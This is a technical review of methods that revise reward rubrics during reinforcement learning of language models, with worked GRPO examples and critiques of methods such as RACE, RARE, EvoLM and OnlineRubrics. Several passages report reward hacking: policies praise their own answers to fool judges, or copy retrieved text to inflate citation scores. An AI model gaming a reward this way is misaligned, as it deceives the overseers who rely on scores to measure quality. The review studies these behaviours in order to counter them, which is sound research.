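# Adaptive and fixed-schedule revision of reward rubrics in reinforcement learning of language models

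## How rubric rewards work and why they stop teaching

A reward rubric is a list of written criteria used to train a language model. A second language model, the judge, scores the first model's answers against the list, and the total is the reward that training tries to increase. Developers usually write the rubric before training begins. Partway through, the model may meet every criterion or learn to earn points without doing what the criteria were meant to reward, and the scores then no longer guide it toward better answers. Many research groups therefore revise the rubric during training. Most do so at times set in advance, but a few wait until the model's scores show that a revision is needed.

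### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities based on scores. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. A procedure scores the answer, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so.

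The score is difficult to produce. *The Rules of the Game* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes two established sources for it. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It can rate any text, but its standards are hidden in its weights. A verifiable reward comes from an objective check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program, and no such check exists for a research report.

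Rubrics make it possible to score open-ended work against standards that people can read. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces them back to educational assessment. It counts among the forerunners *Constitutional AI* (2022), which guided a model's feedback with written principles, and *Rule Based Rewards* (2024), which turned written rules into rewards for safety training. The current form dates from July 2025, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model use reference answers to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and science prompts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative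 terms, than a policy whose judge gave each answer a single mark out of ten.

The basic reward is a weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

r = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weight at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. They gave pitfall criteria a weight of 0.9 and worded them so that an answer earns the credit by avoiding the error. Other groups allow partial credit. In *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each criterion has a maximum number of points, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available.

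The judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single rating, without a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results this way, although they consider the weighted sum easier to interpret. The algebra below is exact only for the weighted sum.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 0.67 means little until one knows what the policy usually earns on that prompt. Older methods train an additional network to predict this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network: the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a rollout group, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. Each answer then gets an advantage:

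Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the mean reward of the group, σ its standard deviation, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update weights every token of the answer by this number. Most versions also include a penalty that holds the policy near a reference model, and that penalty acts whatever the rewards are.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the question of how to test whether a reaction gives off carbon dioxide. The textbook answer is to bubble the gas through limewater, which turns milky as calcium carbonate forms. Suppose the rubric has three criteria worth one point each, and the policy writes four answers.

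| Answer | Names limewater | Says it turns milky | Explains why | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1.41 |

The mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation about 0.236, so answer A gets (1 − 0.667) / 0.236, or about 1.41. Training makes A more probable and D less probable, and the reward provides no signal for changing the probability of B or C.

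When the policy has improved so much that all four answers earn all three points, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) named this state advantage collapse and showed that the group then contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The same problem occurs when every answer in a group fails. Loss curves and accuracy can look stable throughout, so the spread of rewards within each group needs to be monitored separately.

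*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how, with right-or-wrong rewards, the sampled answers to more and more prompts become all right, while those to the hardest prompts stay all wrong. The model learns only from prompts that get a mix of right and wrong answers. A rubric allows more reward values (three one-point criteria allow four), so exact ties between answers to the same prompt should be less common, but they still occur. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a run with rubric rewards in which 44% of the test groups had collapsed by step 1,000.

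### A saturated criterion is harmless by itself

Tian and colleagues call a criterion saturated when every answer in the group gets full credit on it. The limewater column in the table is already saturated, but it doesn't change the advantages. Without it, the rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.354, and the advantages are still 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

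This is true in general. Let the saturated criterion be worth m points out of a total of M, and let tᵢ be what answer i earns on all the other criteria. Then:

1. The reward is (m + tᵢ) / M, and the group mean is (m + t̄) / M, where t̄ is the average of the tᵢ.
2. Subtracting the mean leaves (tᵢ − t̄) / M. The constant m has gone.
3. The standard deviation of the rewards is the standard deviation of the tᵢ divided by M. Dividing by it removes M as well.

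The result depends only on the other criteria, apart from ε, which is negligible unless the spread is already very small. Without the division, the
protection of step 3 would be lost, and a large saturated criterion would shrink every advantage in the group.

So deleting a saturated criterion gains nothing in the current group, and it removes the penalty for later answers that fail the criterion. A later answer that left out limewater, for example, would no longer lose a point.

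A group's rewards collapse when the other criteria also add up to the same score for every answer, even if those criteria are not saturated. Answers B and C differ on two of the three criteria but have the same total, so a group made up only of answers like these would collapse at a reward of 2/3. Chen and colleagues point out that rewards also tie when the policy writes nearly the same answer several times, and a sharper criterion can do little about that.

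When the scores in a group are nearly tied, normalization magnifies the small differences that remain. Suppose three answers get full marks and the fourth misses one point of three. The advantages are 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the fourth had scored 0.99 instead of 0.67, the advantages would have been practically the same, because dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales any gap to a standard size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompts on which nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, get larger advantages as a result. If most answers already satisfy a rubric and the last remaining gap comes from a judge's error, the policy learns from that error as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

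Saturated groups can also be fixed without a new rubric. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which deals with answers that are either right or wrong, tests changes to the data, the sampled answers, the reward and the advantage formula. One of these changes adds incorrect answers to a group of correct ones, so that the correct ones score higher by comparison. Unlike this method, revising the rubric can also direct the policy toward what to improve next, if the new criterion is a good one.

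### Faults that the scores do not show

Another reason to revise a rubric is that it can fail to reward useful content or discourage padding, even when rewards within a group are well spread. In Rezaei and colleagues' version of the carbon dioxide example, the rubric's criterion is that the answer mention limewater turning milky. Two answers earn full marks, although one adds the useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an accurate but irrelevant note on how calcium carbonate behaves in acid. They also cite an earlier finding that policies trained with rubrics began to praise their own answers, for example by announcing that the following advice was highly relevant, and that judges often believed the praise.

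A rubric's author could hardly have listed these habits before training. They appear because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Reward hacking is the extreme case, in which the reward rises but the quality it should measure does not.

Rezaei and colleagues put a bound on the damage. Assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over some full set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only a part. Training then follows a gradient that differs from the correct one by at most

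√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria)

where the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Every missing criterion that someone finds and adds lowers this ceiling. It is only a ceiling, though, and the actual error may be far below it. The derivation also takes for granted that the written criteria carry the right weights and that the judge applies them correctly, which is generous given how easily self-praise fooled the judges.

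The two reasons for revision require different evidence. Counting the groups with tied scores shows when a rubric has stopped discriminating between answers, but the scores don't reveal a missing criterion. A policy that games the rubric may show rising rewards and plenty of variation between answers. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model read each answer for signs of reward hacking. The system distinguishes defensive updates, which counter bad behaviour, from updates that raise the standard once the policy has mastered the easier requirements. It can also leave the rubric unchanged.

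### When a rubric changes, and what the change responds to

Researchers call nearly all of these methods adaptive or dynamic, but these terms conflate when the rubric changes with what information determines its new content.

*MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the content of its rubric to the policy's errors but revises it on a fixed schedule. The rubric stays the same within each stage of training. At the end of the stage, the method shifts weight toward the groups of criteria that the policy fails more often and clarifies ambiguous wording, whether or not the old rubric was still working. Most of the methods described below combine adaptive content with a fixed schedule in the same way. A method with adaptive timing also takes a measurement at regular intervals, but it revises the rubric only if the measurement crosses a threshold. An informal review, *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*,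 calls the choice of when and how to update "an empirical art rather than a principled science".

A rubric can stay fixed, or it can be revised at every step, periodically (every so many steps or at the end of a phase), or when a set condition triggers a revision. It can also apply to all prompts of a task or to only one. It is unsettled which scope works better, even for rubrics that never change. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list (RaR-Predefined) did worse than rubrics for individual prompts. In video script writing, Tian and colleagues found that a shared rubric did better than per-prompt rubrics by 0.83 points out of 100. They had condensed the shared rubric from the per-prompt ones, which probably made it much stronger than a generic list.

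Several methods in the grid below need a word of introduction:

- OnlineRubrics, from Rezaei and colleagues, adds new criteria for each prompt at every step by comparing pairs of answers.
- RLER, the method behind the research agent DR Tulu, keeps a prompt's original criteria and maintains a changing pool beside them. In the version that Tian and colleagues adapted, it updates the pool each time the prompt comes up.
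- Meta Policy Optimization (MPO) periodically merges refinements into a shared rubric.
- *EvoLM* (2026) trains a rubric generator in alternation with the policy and leaves the judge unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe its phases as fixed in length.
- EvoRubrics and RLCER also train the generation of criteria alongside the policy, EvoRubrics with updates at every step and RLCER by joint optimization of a single model.
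- RACE is the method of Chen and colleagues, and the similarly named RARE that of Tian and colleagues.

| When the rubric changes | Shared rubric | Per-prompt rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Never | RaR-Predefined | Rubrics as Rewards |
| Every step, or every visit to the prompt | AMARIS (global version) | AMARIS (per-prompt version), OnlineRubrics, RLER, EvoRubrics, RLCER |
| Every N steps, or at the end of a phase | MPO, RARE (shared version), MetaRubric | EvoLM |
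| On a trigger | None of these | RARE (per-prompt version), RACE |

*MetaRubric* is in the shared column because it adjusts weights by group of criteria, not by prompt. The rows mean somewhat different things in the two columns. A shared rubric is used in every batch, so a revision takes effect at once across the task. A rubric stored for one prompt can change only when that prompt comes up. The script-writing runs of Tian and colleagues go through the data twice, so each stored rubric can change at most twice. Methods that train a rubric generator, such as EvoLM and RACE, avoid this limit because updating the generator can change the criteria for prompts that the policy has not yet seen.

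## Revising on a fixed schedule

Fixed schedules differ mainly in how long they leave a rubric unchanged. The slowest one described here revises a shared rubric five times in a run of about a hundred training steps. The fastest methods look for new criteria every time the policy answers a prompt. Other methods fall in between, training the policy for a set number of steps and then the rubric generator for the same number.

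### A few revisions of a shared rubric

When the judge is a prompted language model, developers have to tune its prompt by hand, and the policy can learn to exploit flaws in the prompt. To address these problems, *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which uses another model to refine the judge's prompt during training. Tian and colleagues adapted MPO to video scripts as a baseline for their own method, RARE. In their adaptation, a model analyses scored scripts and merges its refinements into a rubric shared by all prompts. They scheduled five evenly spaced revisions for both MPO and the shared-rubric version of RARE, so a difference in results should reflect how each method rewrites the rubric, not how often.

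Their runs lasted 132 steps for 2D animation, 108 for 3D and stop-motion animation and 94 for live action. The first accepted revision came at about step 22, 18 and 16, roughly a sixth of the way through each run. A revision in RARE's shared version goes as follows:

1. Collect the rollout groups of the last three steps. With 32 prompts per step, that is at most 96 groups. Keep those with at least four validly scored scripts, and only one group per prompt. If fewer than 12 prompts remain, skip the revision.
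2. Choose 12 to 16 groups. If more are available, rank them by mean reward and draw from all parts of the ranking, so that the sample includes prompts on which the policy does well and prompts on which it does badly.
3. From each group, take the script whose reward lies closest to the group's median.
4. Give a strong model these scripts, their prompts, the group means and the judge's comments on each criterion. The model tightens criteria that scripts satisfy easily, and it restates criteria that are too hard as preconditions that a judge can observe. The number of criteria (six) and the maximum score of each stay the same.
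5. Have the judge rescore the same scripts. Accept the new rubric only if at least 12 scripts have valid scores under both versions, the new rewards take at least two different values, and the average reward has moved by no more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.
6. Use the accepted rubric from the next step on.

The acceptance test is loose, because a single script that scores differently from the others satisfies the requirement of two values. The scripts also come from different prompts, while GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. A rubric could therefore pass because it separates a script about a ghost from one about a car chase, yet give all eight scripts for the ghost prompt the same score.

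Tian and colleagues measured the effect of a single accepted revision. Starting from the policy just before its first revision, they ran two 20-step training branches, one with the old rubric and one with the new. Both branches had the same optimizer state, random state and order of prompts. After 5 steps, the branch with the new rubric led by 0.12 points out of 100, averaged over the three kinds of video, and after 20 steps it led by 0.79. The lead was still growing at about the time the next revision would have been due. If revisions were much more frequent, the next one would replace the last before the policy's results could clearly show whether it had helped.

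### Alternating phases of policy and rubric training

EvoLM trains a model to write rubrics instead of having an outside model edit them. A single 8-billion-parameter model serves as both policy and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role. A much smaller judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, stays unchanged throughout. For 50 steps the generator writes a rubric for each prompt, the judge scores eight answers against it, and GRPO trains the policy on the scores. For the next 50 steps GRPO trains the generator. It writes several candidate rubrics for one prompt, and the judge applies each of them to the same two answers, one of which counts as the better. A candidate's reward is

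R = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × F

where F is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 if not. A well-formed rubric that leads the judge to score the answers 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.51. If both answers get full marks, the rubric earns only the 0.30 for its format, so training pushes the generator away from saturated rubrics. The format term turned out to be essential. In a run without it, *EvoLM* reports, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

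The pairs need no human labels. In temporal contrast, the policy's current answer counts as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. EvoLM also makes pairs in two other ways. The policy can guess the question from a good answer and then answer the guessed question, which gives a response that may miss the original question. It can also answer once with the rubric in view and once without, and the first answer counts as better. EvoLM describes an equal mixture of all three methods as the default, but its table of ablations (runs that change one design choice at a time) marks temporal contrast alone as the main configuration. Temporal contrast alone averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for the mixture.

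Temporal contrast assumes that the policy has improved between the older answer and the newer one. If the policy has instead learned to game the rubric, the newer answer still counts as better, and the generator learns to reward the gaming.

*EvoLM* also tested how long the phases should be, with K steps for the policy and then K for the generator:

| Phase length K | Accuracy of the rubrics (%) | Policy average over twelve benchmarks (%) |
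|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.4 | 67.9 |
| 10 | 44.5 | 68.5 |
| 20 | 46.9 | 68.6 |
| 50 | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 48.5 | 68.7 |

The middle column gives results on RewardBench 2, which tests whether the judge picks the best of several answers when using the generated rubrics. Because both phases have the same length, changing K affects only how much the policy changes before the generator is updated, not the balance between policy training and rubric training.

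The best and worst policies are 1.4 points apart, and the scores for lengths from 10 to 100 are within 0.8 points of one another. When Wu and colleagues evaluated each of their own trained models five times, the results on single benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.23 to 1.48 points. An average over twelve benchmarks varies less, but separate training runs add variation, so the lead of K = 50 over K = 100 may be chance. The weak result at K = 2 is a little more informative, because switching every two steps did no better than training the generator before the policy and then keeping it fixed. Policies trained with the fixed generator scored 68.0% and 68.3%, depending on how the generator's pairs were made.

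The most accurate rubrics, at K = 100, did not produce the best policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor guide to how often to retrain the rubric generator.

### The argument that alternation steadies training

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give a mathematical argument for alternating between training the rubric generator and training the judge. Their method, Rubric-ARM, finishes training both before policy training starts, and the policy then learns from their verdicts. The schedule therefore governs how the reward is built, and the rubric generator does not adapt to the policy later.

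The training data are pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one. After a warm-up on example rubrics and judgments, each round uses a fresh portion of the data:

1. The generator writes one rubric for each pair and stores it. The judge trains on these stored rubrics, with a reward of 1 when it picks the preferred answer and an extra reward for addressing every criterion in the required form.
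2. The judge stops changing, and the generator trains. A rubric earns 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer with its help, and 0 otherwise.

If both models changed at once, each would be learning from the other while the other's behaviour was shifting. Xu and colleagues express this concern in terms of gradient variance, which measures how much the estimated update varies from one sample to the next. When the variance is high, each update depends mostly on chance.

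Let p be the probability that the judge is right under a given rubric, and let u_j be the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's correct verdict. With a stored rubric, the estimated update is u_j with probability p and zero otherwise, because a wrong verdict earns nothing. Its variance is

p(1 − p)‖u_j‖²

While the generator trains, the rubric is a random sample too. With u_r for the gradient of the rubric's log-probability, the variance becomes

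E[p(1 − p)‖u_r‖²] + Var(p·u_r)

The first term again comes from the judge's correct and incorrect judgments. The second arises because different rubrics move the update in different directions. The theorem is that the generator's variance exceeds the judge's. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge should train first, on fixed rubrics.

The theorem requires that the generator's gradient is not too small beside the judge's:

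‖u_r‖ / ‖u_j‖ > √[(1 − p) / (1 − p + Cp)]

Here C = Var(p·u_r) / E[p²‖u_r‖²] measures how much the rubrics disagree, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge is right 70% of the time and C is 0.5, the generator's gradient must be at least 68% as long as the judge's. Xu and colleagues call this condition mild because both models write texts of similar length from the same vocabulary, so their gradients should be similar in size.

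The proof establishes less than it seems to. For any one value of p, the condition is just the conclusion rearranged. It comes from replacing Var(p·u_r) with C·p²‖u_r‖², requiring the sum to exceed p(1 − p)‖u_j‖², and solving for the ratio of the gradients. The comparison is also uneven because it counts variation between rubrics against the generator but not against the judge, although a different stored rubric would have given the judge a different update. Finally, the theorem omits simultaneous training, which alternation is supposed to improve on.

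The experiment also did not test whether alternating between the judge and the generator beats updating both together, since both versions it compared alternate. Training the judge first gave an average of 74.8 on tests of preference prediction, and training the generator first gave 72.4. With a majority vote of five judgments, the figures were 76.2 and 74.9. These results support training the judge first.

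### New criteria at every step or every visit

OnlineRubrics, from Rezaei and colleagues, looks for new criteria before every policy update. The current policy and a control model each answer every prompt in the batch eight times. The control model can be the policy from before training or from one step earlier. Another language model compares the answers in pairs, one from each source, and turns any difference that the rubric doesn't yet cover into a weighted criterion. It is instructed to base each criterion on at least one of the two answers and to write criteria that separate helpful answers from answers that game the system. It may also return no criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged. The judge scores the answers against both the original and new criteria, and then the policy is updated.

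Rezaei and colleagues use pairs because they found that models identify new criteria more easily by comparing two answers than by examining one. Adding eight criteria nearly doubles the rubrics for their general-purpose prompts, which have 10.4 human-written criteria on average, compared with 18 for their science and mathematics prompts.

The list of new criteria starts empty at each step, so when a prompt comes up again in the next pass through the data, the comparison begins from the original rubric. A bad criterion can therefore distort only one update for its prompt, but the method has to find a recurring fault again each time.

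RLER keeps the criteria it discovers during training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for a research agent, a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model gets the search results for each question and writes initial criteria that stay in force throughout. (For about 4,000 of some 9,000 training questions, the dataset already supplied rubrics.) At each step, the rubric-writing model reads all the sampled answers to a question, the documents that the policy found, and the current criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't yet reward, and negative ones for bad habits. One such habit was copying retrieved text word for word, which raises the measured precision of the citations.

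To keep the list short, RLER scores the answers on each added criterion, deletes any criterion on which all answers score the same, and retains only the few whose scores have the highest standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the standard deviation across eight answers is 0.5 if four pass and 0.33 if seven pass. This method therefore favours criteria that about half the answers meet, and it can drop a criterion that catches a serious error in one of the eight answers and keep a less important one.

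RLER uses the scores to choose which criteria to keep, but it requests new criteria at every step, even when the old ones still separate the answers well.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the policy and the rubric generator within the same step. Both use one base model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that only its own training changes. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several complete rubrics, and the judge scores every answer against every rubric. With three answers and two rubrics, the scores might look like this:

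| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Answer C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0 | 0.41 | |

An answer's reward is its average score over the rubrics. Rubric 1 is saturated, but the policy can still learn from rubric 2. The generator's reward includes the standard deviation in the bottom row, so the generator learns to write more rubrics like rubric 2. The standard deviation alone would also reward an irrelevant criterion that happened to divide the answers, so the generator's reward has three further terms. These favor criteria that differ from one another in meaning, resemble a rubric written in advance, and help the policy revise its answers. After scoring, GRPO updates both adapters, and the updated generator writes the rubrics for the next batch.

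Ding and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods, including OnlineRubrics, which they say often revise rubrics only about once per pass through the data. This misdescribes OnlineRubrics' overall schedule, since its algorithm runs at every step. It is nearly accurate for an individual prompt, though, because each prompt comes up once per pass, and Rezaei and colleagues made three passes. EvoRubrics avoids the wait between passes by training its generator.

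AMARIS, by Wu and colleagues, also revises a shared rubric at every step by default. A model writes a diagnosis of each answer, the system summarizes the step's diagnoses, and another model edits the rubric using the summary and records from earlier steps. This runs in the background while the policy trains, so the rubric in use may lag, but by at most one version, because training pauses if the revision falls further behind. To help the per-prompt version, Wu and colleagues used large batches of 256 prompts and sampled only four answers to each, so that every prompt would come up again sooner.

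The four methods all work at every step, but they differ in how soon a new criterion affects the policy and in whether it lasts:

| Method | When new criteria first affect the reward | What remains for later steps |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | In the same update | The original criteria only |
| RLER | In the same update | The original criteria, and the added ones whose scores vary most |
| EvoRubrics | The sampled rubrics count at once; the updated generator writes from the next step on | The generator's changed weights |
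| AMARIS | In a later step, or at the prompt's next visit | The edited rubric and the records |

### Collapse under fixed phases

Chen and colleagues studied how rewards change over a long run of fixed phases. Following EvoLM, they trained one 8-billion-parameter model in alternating phases of fixed length. Every 200 steps, they had it answer the same 100 prompts and counted the groups in which all rewards were exactly equal. They also checked the rubrics for valid format, criteria of 40 characters or fewer (a sign of vague labels), and redundancy, where meeting one criterion largely implies meeting another.

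| Share (%) | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid rubrics | 70 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 82 |
| Criteria that are short labels | 9 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Rubrics with redundant criteria | 28 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Groups with equal rewards | 32 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 44 |

Each figure in the bottom row is based on only 100 prompts, so its standard error is four to five points. The first four figures are therefore indistinguishable. Roughly 30% of groups provided no learning signal from early on. The rise to 44% is probably real, though it comes from one checkpoint of one run.

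Chen and colleagues take the table as evidence that better rubrics don't guarantee more informative rewards. That fits the results up to step 600, when the share of valid rubrics rose from 70% to 99% and collapse barely changed, but not the end of the run, when validity dropped to 82%, short labels became more common and collapse jumped. Malformed rubrics can't fully explain the collapse, because there were more of them at step 200 than at step 1,000, yet fewer groups had collapsed.

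The policy had meanwhile almost stopped improving. Its average over five benchmarks was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000. Near-perfect scores explain only part of this plateau. The policy already scored above 95% on grade-school mathematics, but only about 31% on a test of factual knowledge and 54% on graduate-level science questions. Until step 800, about 70% of the groups still had differing rewards, so the policy had something to learn from for most of the period in which its average hardly moved. The collapse therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause. The rubrics may have been rewarding qualities that these benchmarks don't measure.

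A stalled policy could also damage the rubrics. If the rerun kept EvoLM's temporal contrast, the generator's training labels still ranked new answers above answers from up to 100 steps earlier. Once the policy stalled, the new answers were hardly better, so those labels would have been close to arbitrary. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain why the rubrics got worse late in the run.

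Their own explanation is that a fixed schedule treats two different problems alike. Suppose that four answers to the carbon dioxide question all earn full marks. In the first case, one answer explains the chemistry, another is padded, and a third leaves out a useful caution. The rubric has missed these differences, and a more precise criterion would give the answers different scores. In the second case, the policy has written nearly the same answer four times. A harder criterion might lower every reward from 1 to 0.7 but leave the answers tied. Rewriting the rubric for that group is wasted effort because the group needs more varied answers.

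Under fixed phases, the policy trains on both kinds of group for its full 50 steps, and the generator then trains for 50 steps whether or not weak rubrics were the problem. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but don't distinguish weak rubrics from practically identical answers. A method that revises at every step will still generate new criteria in the second case.

Some of the methods can skip a scheduled change. OnlineRubrics' comparison may find nothing, RARE may reject a rewritten rubric, and AMARIS may leave its rubric as it is. These safeguards can cancel a scheduled revision but cannot trigger an earlier one. This matters most on slow schedules such as RARE's, where a rubric that stops working just after a revision stays in use for another 16 to 22 steps. Even a schedule that took rewards into account would need the text of the answers to identify the problem, because both groups in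 the example have the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 1.

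## Revising when the policy's scores call for it

RACE, from Chen and colleagues, tries to distinguish weak rubrics from near-identical answers by measuring how much both the answers and their rewards differ. It retrains its rubric generator only once a large share of groups has saturated. RARE, from Tian and colleagues, checks each criterion in a prompt's rubric individually and can replace one as soon as all eight answers earn full marks on it, even if the group's rewards still differ.

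### How RACE sorts rollout groups

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* notes that researchers usually monitor reinforcement learning through the policy's entropy, its divergence from a reference model and the size of its gradients. RACE computes the standard deviation σ of the eight rewards in each group and the share of reward pairs that are tied. A pair counts as tied if its rewards differ by less than a small tolerance. At the initial thresholds, a group fails this check if σ is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of its 28 pairs are tied.

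| Rewards of the eight answers | Tied pairs | Share tied | σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.9, two at 0.8 | 16 of 28 | 0.57 | 0.043 | Passes |
| Seven at 0.9, one at 0.8 | 21 of 28 | 0.75 | 0.033 | Fails on ties |
| Seven at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 21 of 28 | 0.75 | 0.265 | Fails on ties |
| Two each at 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88 | 4 of 28 | 0.14 | 0.011 | Fails on σ |

In the first row, the six equal rewards give 15 tied pairs and the other two give one more. Raising one answer's reward from 0.8 to 0.9 produces the second row, which fails on ties although σ is still above 0.03.

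The third row shows a weakness of the tie test. One answer is far worse than the rest, so the policy has something clear to learn, but the share of ties doesn't measure the size of the gap. At a threshold of 0.70, RACE excludes any group of eight in which seven answers tie, even if the eighth contains a severe error.

RACE uses GRPO to train the policy only on the groups that pass. Excluding exact ties changes little, because their advantages are already zero. Excluding near-ties like the fourth row matters more, because normalization would magnify small errors by the judge.

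RACE then measures how much the answers in each failed group vary in wording and meaning. For wording, it divides the number of distinct trigrams (runs of three consecutive words or tokens) by the total number of trigrams in all eight answers. For meaning, a separate model converts each answer into a vector, and RACE averages the cosine distance between the vectors over all 28 pairs. The distance is zero when two vectors point in the same direction.

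If both measures are low, RACE labels the group diversity-collapsed and does nothing more with it. Otherwise it labels the group rubric-failed, on the grounds that the answers vary but the rubric does not distinguish between them. It then stores that group's prompt, with the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, in a pool of up to 2,048 such cases that is later used to train the rubric generator.

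Eight paraphrases of one answer have almost the same meaning but different wording. Because both measures must be low, such a group can count as a failure of the rubric, even though a new criterion could do little for it except reward particular wording.

Chen and colleagues list 0.05 as the ratio of distinct trigrams below which a group's wording counts as too uniform, but even identical answers may not fall below it. If the policy writes the same answer eight times and no trigram recurs within the answer, one trigram in eight is distinct, a ratio of 0.125. The ratio would fall below 0.05 only if fewer than 40% of the answer's own trigrams were distinct. Taken at face value, this setting would send most groups of identical answers to the rubric generator, which is the waste that the sorting is supposed to prevent.

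### Starting and ending a rubric phase

RACE uses a single model as policy and rubric generator and trains it in one role at a time. During a policy phase, it calculates the share of saturated groups in each batch of 64. A group counts as saturated here if its mean reward is high and σ is at most 0.06, which is twice the limit used for sorting. Since one batch may be unusual, RACE smooths the share over time:

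new average = α × current share + (1 − α) × old average

The average starts from zero in each policy phase, and a rubric phase begins when the average reaches a threshold, initially 0.40. With a smoothing factor α of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, and half of the groups saturated at every step, the average after t steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ). It is 0.395 after seven steps and 0.416 after eight, so the rubric phase begins after the eighth step. If every group were saturated, it would begin after the third. A single fully saturated batch would raise the average by at most 0.2.

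This trigger uses only the rewards, so a group of eight identical good answers counts as saturated. A rubric phase can therefore begin largely because the policy has become repetitive. Groups in which every answer scores poorly don't count toward the trigger, although RACE may store pairs from them.

In the rubric phase, the generator writes eight candidate rubrics for each stored prompt, and the judge scores the two stored answers under each candidate. The candidate's reward is

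(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) / max(old margin, 0.05)

limited to the range from −1 to 1. The old margin is the gap between the two answers under the rubric in use when RACE stored them. The phase ends when the average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average over the five steps before.

This reward can plateau while the rubrics could still become sharper. If the old rubric scored two answers at 0.9 and 0.8, a new rubric that also puts them 0.1 apart earns 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. This is the maximum, so a rubric that puts them 0.3 apart earns no more. Whenever the old margin was at least 0.05, the generator can earn full reward just by matching that margin.

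The result of the plateau test also depends heavily on chance. Each step covers 64 pairs. If the average reward varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an assumed figure), the difference between two five-step averages has a standard error of about 0.04, eight times the threshold of 0.005. A generator that was still improving could easily appear to have stopped.

### Controllers that pull the timing toward a target

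A fixed threshold of 0.40 might lead to very long policy phases early in training and very short ones later. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust it after completed phases, aiming at an average policy phase of 25 steps:

new threshold = old threshold − η × (average length − 25) / 25

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The threshold rises if recent policy phases averaged 20 steps and falls if they averaged 30, in which case the next rubric phase tends to start sooner. A similar rule steers rubric phases toward 12 steps by changing how much improvement is needed to continue.

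Saturation therefore only partly determines when the rubric is revised. A sudden wave of saturation can bring forward the next rubric phase, but if saturation became permanently slower, the controller would lower the threshold until policy phases were again about 25 steps long. Over a long run, the average interval is largely set in advance, as in *EvoLM*, which uses 50-step phases, and the amount of saturation needed to start a revision varies.

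The length of a rubric phase can hardly vary. The plateau test needs two complete windows of five steps, so each phase lasts at least ten steps, and the target is only 12. By the end of the run, RACE had made 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates. Policy phases averaged roughly 24 steps, so there were about 21 of them, each followed by about ten rubric steps. Most rubric phases must have ended almost as soon as they could, as one would expect from such a noisy test.

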